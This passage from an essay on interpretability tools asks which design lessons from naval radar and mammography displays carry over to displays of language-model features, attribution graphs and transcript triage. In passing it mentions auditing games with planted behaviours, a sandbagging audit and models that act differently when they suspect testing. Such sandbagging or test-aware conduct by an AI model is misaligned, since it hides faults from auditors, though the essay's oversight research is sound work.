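The result seems to conflict with the successes in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted behaviour often activates concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, so looking for something out of place works well. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, which doesn't stand out in a list of active features. A display that helps analysts in auditing games could therefore fail to help them explain everyday mistakes.

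Anyone with access to the model could run the changed prompt instead of predicting the result, so the task is only a stand-in for harder cases. The method also needs behaviours whose cause someone can edit in the prompt, so it can't directly test, for example, whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested.

All the predictors were AI models, but the same claims would work in an experiment with people. The experiment on the fat content of meals showed that predicting an AI's answer was a misleading substitute for deciding whether to trust its advice. But for an analyst who has to explain a model, predicting its response to a changed prompt is much closer to the real task. A set of evaluation cases costs about $1.90 in model fees per behaviour, and one run produces more than 1,700 of them, so each participant could judge cases they had never seen, some with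 a feature display and some without.

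## Which findings from spatial displays carry over to model data

Until someone runs that experiment with people, designers of interpretability tools have to borrow findings from fields that have tested their displays more thoroughly, mainly air defence and radiology. Whether a borrowed finding holds for model data depends on why it held for the original display. Radar screens and X-rays have four useful properties, and most model data lack some or all of them.

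### What radar screens and X-rays provide

Positions on these displays have a fixed meaning. Two symbols an inch apart on a naval map always stand for aircraft the same distance apart. Fabrikant (2004), in *Abstraction and Scale in Spatialisation*, notes that the data behind abstract maps have no inherent spatial properties. Model data have some order, because tokens and layers each follow a sequence, but the features within a layer have no natural neighbours on a screen.

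The symbols on a naval display also have agreed meanings, such as "hostile aircraft", whereas a feature's label is a guess that may be wrong.

Spatial displays also have a known rule for which items are relevant. Navy personnel could describe what makes an aircraft threatening, and developers can train screening software on confirmed cancers. Finally, people who use these displays can later learn whether they were right. Radiologists learn this from biopsies and interval cancers, but an analyst who wrongly concludes that a model is honest may never find out.

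| Display | Positions | Symbols | Rule for relevance | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval map | Real places | Settled | Experts' threat cues | The aircraft attacks or doesn't |
| Mammogram | Real places | Shared medical terms | Signs of cancer | Biopsy or interval cancer |
| SHAP chart | Order of the bars | Named inputs | Size of the attribution | True price or income |
| Feature map | Calculated | Guessed labels | None without a question | None for most features |
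| Attribution graph | Token and layer order | Guessed labels | Influence on one output | Effect of changing a feature |
| Trait gauge | Chosen by the designer | Traits defined in advance | The chosen traits | Later replies |
| Audit of a planted behaviour | None | Guessed labels | Unknown to the analyst | The planted behaviour |

Attribution graphs are the most similar to the naval map because their layout is partly real and they have a measure of relevance and a way to test conclusions. Feature maps are the least similar. In an auditing game, the researchers who planted the behaviour know the outcome, but someone auditing an ordinary model has no known outcome to check against.

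### Dimming less relevant items

Dimming works only if the software has a rule for deciding what is relevant and users can recognise the rule's mistakes, as the Navy users could.

An attribution graph meets the first condition, because a node's influence score predicts fairly well how much the output changes when researchers remove the feature it represents. Fading weak nodes instead of deleting them is therefore reasonable, though the teams that built these graphs haven't compared the two designs in user tests. The benefit would probably be smaller than it was for the naval maps, because even a pruned graph is far more crowded. Fading the nodes and hiding most edges until the analyst selects a node might be a workable compromise.

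Dimming would probably fail on a map that an analyst opens without a question in mind, because there would be no sensible basis for choosing what to dim. The nearest test on model data is the filtered feature list in *AuditBench*, which gave little benefit. That test removed features instead of dimming them, and the reader was an AI agent, so it is weak evidence of how people would perform with a dimmed display.

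### Cueing and listing changes

Change blindness comes from the limits of human attention, so it should affect someone watching activations as much as someone watching aircraft. However, an attention cue needs a definition of change. A sudden descent is meaningful because aircraft usually move smoothly, but a feature can go from zero to its maximum and back within three tokens of ordinary text, so a display that pulsed each time would pulse constantly. The chat cues for trait scores are the closest test on model data, but they were not tested separately from the live chart.

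A list of changes beside the picture is more likely to carry over, because a row of text doesn't depend on positions. For an analyst checking what an update did to a model, each row could give a prompt, a feature, and the feature's activation before and after the update, and selecting the row could open the passage. Unlike aircraft, features don't automatically keep their identity, so the analyst would need to use the same SAE on both versions of the model and check that it still works on the new one. Separately trained SAEs number their features differently, so feature 3450 in one may be unrelated to feature 3450 in the other.

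The naval software also had fixed thresholds for a significant change. A designer of model displays could base a threshold on harmless variation, for example by listing only changes larger than those produced by rewording the prompt. The naval experiments support the list format, but they can't show whether this threshold would identify the changes that matter.

### Triage by score

Software can triage transcripts as easily as mammograms, because triage doesn't depend on spatial position. It does depend on knowing outcomes. Screening programmes, for example, can choose a threshold and later count the cancers in the low-risk group.

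The screening trials give reasonable grounds for triaging AI conversations when the problem is known and has plenty of confirmed examples. To check this, researchers could mix transcripts from models with planted behaviours into the low-score group and count how many the analysts miss. This would underestimate the miss rate if planted behaviours are easier to spot than natural ones.

Triage would probably fail on an unknown kind of problem without anyone noticing. The sandbagging audit also suggests that even a useful score helps little if analysts can't validate it.

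### Grouping by nearness

People treat neighbouring dots as similar whatever the dots stand for, so the perceptual effect carries over very well to model data. Montello and colleagues found that even a fairly sparse concentration of dots made two documents seem related to the students they tested. But inferring similarity from closeness can be wrong on a feature map, which distorts distances far more than a naval map does at this scale.

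Even a map with accurate distances can be the wrong display. Dennis and Carte (1998), in *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, compared maps with tables on business tasks, some of which depended on which areas were next to each other. People with maps were faster on both kinds of task, but they were more accurate only on the tasks that depended on adjacency and less accurate on the others. An analyst whose question doesn't involve similarity may likewise work faster with a feature map than with a table but choose worse features, so speed alone would be poor evidence that the map was helping.

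### Decluttering without knowing what to look for

The main obstacle to borrowing from the naval display is that decluttering requires a measure of relevance, which an analyst looking for an unknown problem may not have. The Navy's software could dim an airliner because everyone agreed on what the operators were looking for. An analyst would have to know in advance which features indicate a model's hidden fault, and working that out is most of the diagnosis.

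Suppose a layer has 16,384 features, only one of which would reveal the problem, and the display has room for 50. If the ranking is unrelated to the problem, the chance that this feature is on the list is about 0.3%. Looking again doesn't help, because the same ranking of the same data produces the same list. A random sample of 50 has the same chance of including the feature, but if the display draws a new sample each time, the chance that the feature has appeared at least once rises, though only to 26% after 100 samples.

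A ranking can be worse than chance when it systematically excludes the right features, as the *AuditBench* filter may have done by removing features about style.

Deciding what is relevant is much easier when the analyst has a particular output to explain. In the question about Kobe Bryant, a feature was relevant if removing it made "Sacramento" less likely. Relevance is also easier to judge when the analyst is checking a claim, because the claim determines which evidence would count against it. The problem mainly affects the first search, before anyone knows which output or claim to examine.

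One partial solution is to rank features by how much their activity differs between the model under review and an earlier version. Reviewers don't have to guess the topic of the problem, but they do have to assume it is new, so this ranking would miss a fault that both versions share. Ranking features by how out of place they seem is also limited, because it works better for planted behaviours than for natural mistakes.

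A display could also show several rankings side by side and reserve some space for a random sample. Every ranking is a guess about what matters, and an analyst who sees only one may forget that.

As auditors document more real failures, researchers may be able to write better rules for models, similar to the ones Liebhaber and Feher wrote for aircraft. Such rules would still give a low score to a failure unlike any before it, just as the naval rules would underrate an attacker that flew exactly like an airliner.

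### Bars, angles and shades

Some design choices don't depend on whether a feature matters, such as whether to show its activation as a bar, a shade or a number. Many studies have measured how accurately people read each of these.

*Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984) proposed an influential ranking of visual encodings by how accurately people read them. Position along a common scale comes first, followed by position on separate but identical scales. Length, direction and angle tie for third, area is fourth, volume and curvature tie for fifth, and shading and colour saturation come last.

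They tested part of this ranking in two experiments, each with usable answers from 51 people. Participants estimated what percentage one value was of a larger one, and the researchers scored each answer as

$$\text{error} = \log_2\left(|\text{judged} - \text{true}| + \tfrac{1}{8}\right)$$

On this scale, each extra unit means roughly double the error. Someone who answers 54% when the truth is 50% scores about 2, and someone who answers 58% scores about 3. Average errors for lengths without a common baseline were 1.4 to 2.5 times those for positions on a common scale. Errors for angles in pie charts were nearly twice as large as those for positions in bar charts. The low rank of shading and colour was a hypothesis, because the two experiments did not test them.

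Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the comparison online with about 50 people per chart. Participants again judged positions more accurately than lengths, and areas were harder to judge than positions. Participants judged angles no worse than lengths, contrary to some theories. Zeng and Battle's review of 59 papers, summarised in *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps* (2026), also found that position was consistently accurate, while the usefulness of colour, size and shape depended on the task.

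For attributions, this favours bars that start from a common zero line. Wu's lecture *Model Visualization* applies the ranking to the scores of individual words. It recommends bars when the reader wants exact values and colour when a rough order at a glance is enough. This advice is a sensible inference from the general research, and it suits feature pages, where shading lets an analyst read the text and the activations together. The lecture doesn't report a test of whether analysts draw better conclusions with bars or colour.

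### Where the ranking breaks down

Estimating a ratio between two values is a small part of what analysts do. McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, briefly showed people two, four or eight values and asked them to redraw them from memory. The usual ranking of visual channels did not hold, even for two values. The number of values and other factors had about ten times as much influence on performance as the choice between bars, lines, shades and other marks. People did worse with eight values than with four in every format.

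An analyst comparing two feature pages that don't fit on one screen relies on memory in a similar way. Cutting a panel from eight scores to four may help with such comparisons more than redrawing all eight. But someone then has to choose which four to keep, which brings back the relevance problem.

Visual properties that help people read values accurately can be less effective at attracting attention. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven visual properties with 105 people. When people estimated values from single marks without axes or gridlines, length was among the most accurate properties, and area was poor. When people saw a group of marks for a tenth of a second, they detected an odd one out most reliably if it differed in area, although other cues in the images may have helped. Length was only moderately good for detection. A larger dot may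 therefore be a good way to flag a feature that needs attention, but it is likely to be a poor way to show the feature's exact activation.

Lee and colleagues also measured how much varying one visual property affects how accurately people read another. People estimated length about as accurately when colour varied, so a tool can probably colour attribution bars by sign without making them harder to read. Varying a colour's lightness made its saturation significantly harder to judge, so showing activation by saturation and attribution by lightness on the same token would be a poor design.

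People also differ widely in which charts they read best. Davis, Pu and colleagues collected 130,800 judgements from 109 people for *The Risks of Ranking*. Bar charts were best on average, but 20% to 25% of people consistently did better with another type of chart. The researchers expect fewer than 40% of people to share the standard order of bar charts first and pie charts second. A tool for a handful of analysts could test them instead of relying on an average, as long as it measured their accuracy and not just their preference.

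People can also read a mark accurately without understanding it. Most people in the survey by Kaur and colleagues couldn't correctly describe the score axis of a SHAP chart. They may have judged the lengths of the bars accurately without knowing what the lengths measured.

### Matching the display to the question

Cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, predicts that people solve problems faster and more accurately when the form of the information matches the task. As Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues explain in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (2026), the theory rests on a distinction between spatial tasks, which involve relationships in the data and are suited to graphs, and symbolic tasks, which involve extracting particular values and are suited to tables.

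*Cognitive Fit* (Vessey and Galletta, 1991) tested the theory with 128 business students, who answered questions about bank accounts. For example, students had to find the month with the greatest difference between deposits and withdrawals (a spatial task) or the exact amount for a given month (a symbolic task), according to *Decision making with visualizations* (Padilla et al., 2018). Matching the display to the task markedly improved performance on symbolic tasks. Participants preferred tables to graphs overall, and Vessey and Galletta concluded that designers should study the task rather than try to satisfy each manager's wishes.

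For model data, the theory suggests using a number or table to show how active a feature was on a token, and a diagram to show which other features led to it. Analysts often want to know both within a minute, so linking the two displays is better than choosing between them.

Keller and colleagues point out that much of the early evidence comes from simple tasks such as finding a value. In their experiment, participants did a harder task, deciding whether a vehicle approaching a military checkpoint was hostile. Each participant learned one of three displays of the same three-question model: a full decision tree, a table of risks, or a sparse tree that ends as soon as the answer is certain. All three displays gave the same answers, but people learned the sparse tree fastest, applied it most accurately under time pressure and remembered it best.

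This is direct evidence that layout matters when people use a model, though the model was tiny compared with a neural network. The sparse tree also left out only questions whose answers could no longer change the result, whereas an attribution graph may drop nodes that still affect the model's output.

Software could also answer the analyst's questions in words. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chatbot for the same kind of factory data. The chatbot reduced mental workload overall and saved time on easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as tasks became more complex. Neither interface was consistently more accurate. An assistant that answers questions about a model's features might show the same pattern, which would be a reason to keep the underlying evidence on screen for difficult judgements.

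### Putting related information together

Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell formulated a related rule in 1995, the proximity compatibility principle. A display should put pieces of information close together if people need to combine them, and set a piece apart if people need to concentrate on it alone. Pieces can count as close if they are near each other, share a colour, are joined by a line or form a single shape.

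Umananth and Vessey (1991), in *Presentation of Multiattribute Data*, found that when people had a lot of information to consider, they performed better with schematic faces whose parts represented different values than with graphs or tables. The sunburst chart of a chatbot's traits also combines values into a single shape, so it should be better for forming an overall impression of the chatbot than for carefully checking its sycophancy score. A separate bar would be better for that check.

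Feature maps can also conflict with this principle. They place similar features close together, but an analyst may need to compare features that are far apart, such as one for the user's identity and one for flattery. Moving those two together would make them look more similar than they are. A separate panel can show selected features side by side without changing the map's layout.

### Clutter that software can measure

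If designers could measure clutter automatically, they could compare layouts before testing them on people. Ruth Rosenholtz and colleagues presented several such measures in 2007 and found that they correlated well with people's performance in searching complex images. One of them, feature congestion, is based on the idea that a display is cluttered if a new item would not easily stand out. "Feature" here means a visual property such as colour, contrast or orientation.

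Let $x$ be the item's visual properties, $\mu$ the average properties of its surroundings and $\Sigma$ a matrix that describes how much those surroundings vary. The item's distance from its surroundings is

$$\Delta = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

If only brightness varies, an item's conspicuousness is the number of standard deviations between its brightness and the average of its surroundings. A symbol 30 units brighter than average is 6 standard deviations away if the surroundings have a standard deviation of 5, but only 1.5 away if they have a standard deviation of 20. The second background is more cluttered because the same symbol is less conspicuous against it. The full measure combines the variation in several properties at several scales.

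A measure like this could detect overlapping edges in an attribution graph or too many colours on a feature map. It would miss clutter of meaning, which comes from items that are easy to see but useless for the task. Suppose an analyst wants to know why a model recommended a dose of medicine. A neat list of ten features about the drug and the patient would get nearly the same clutter score as one with nine features about punctuation and one useful feature, because the lists look nearly the same. The second list would waste most of the analyst's time, and deleting its one useful feature would make it look slightly tidier.

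Measuring clutter of meaning requires a task with a correct answer and can't be done by calculations on the pixels alone. A researcher could remove a group of items and test whether analysts become faster or more accurate, as the naval researchers did with dimming.

### Whether abstract data need their own studies

One view is that perception works the same way whatever the data. The eye receives the same pattern of light whether a dot stands for an aircraft or a feature, so designers shouldn't have to repeat decades of research for each new subject. Cleveland and McGill's results partly support this, since they found no difference in accuracy between people with technical jobs and people with little technical experience. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) go further and propose evaluating displays with computer models of human vision that receive only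 the image. In a first demonstration, such a model reproduced established results on how people judge correlations in scatterplots.

Yet Reda and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that findings from one dataset may not hold for another. They describe experiments in which people had to find the odd one out among several colour-coded maps. With the same task and type of data, a rainbow colour scale worked best when the odd map differed in its overall distribution, while shades of a single colour worked best when it differed in a small local detail.

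Nearly all activations are zero, and a few are very large. On a linear colour scale, one extreme token could make all the moderately active ones look almost blank. The experiments by McColeman and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues used values spread evenly over a range, so designers should check how their own data are distributed before relying on the results.

Findings about what people see in a display mostly carry over to model data, but findings about what they conclude from it mostly don't, because conclusions depend on knowing the subject. Designers can assume that analysts will overlook unmarked changes and misjudge areas, but not that they will reject a misleading highlight as readily as a naval officer would. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing naval officers the same screen of bright and faint dots in two sessions, with some dots wrongly bright, and telling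 them that the dots are aircraft in the first session and features of a model in the second. The officers should find the brightest dots equally fast both times. If they corrected fewer errors in the second session, the difference would have to come from their knowledge of the data, since the image would be identical.
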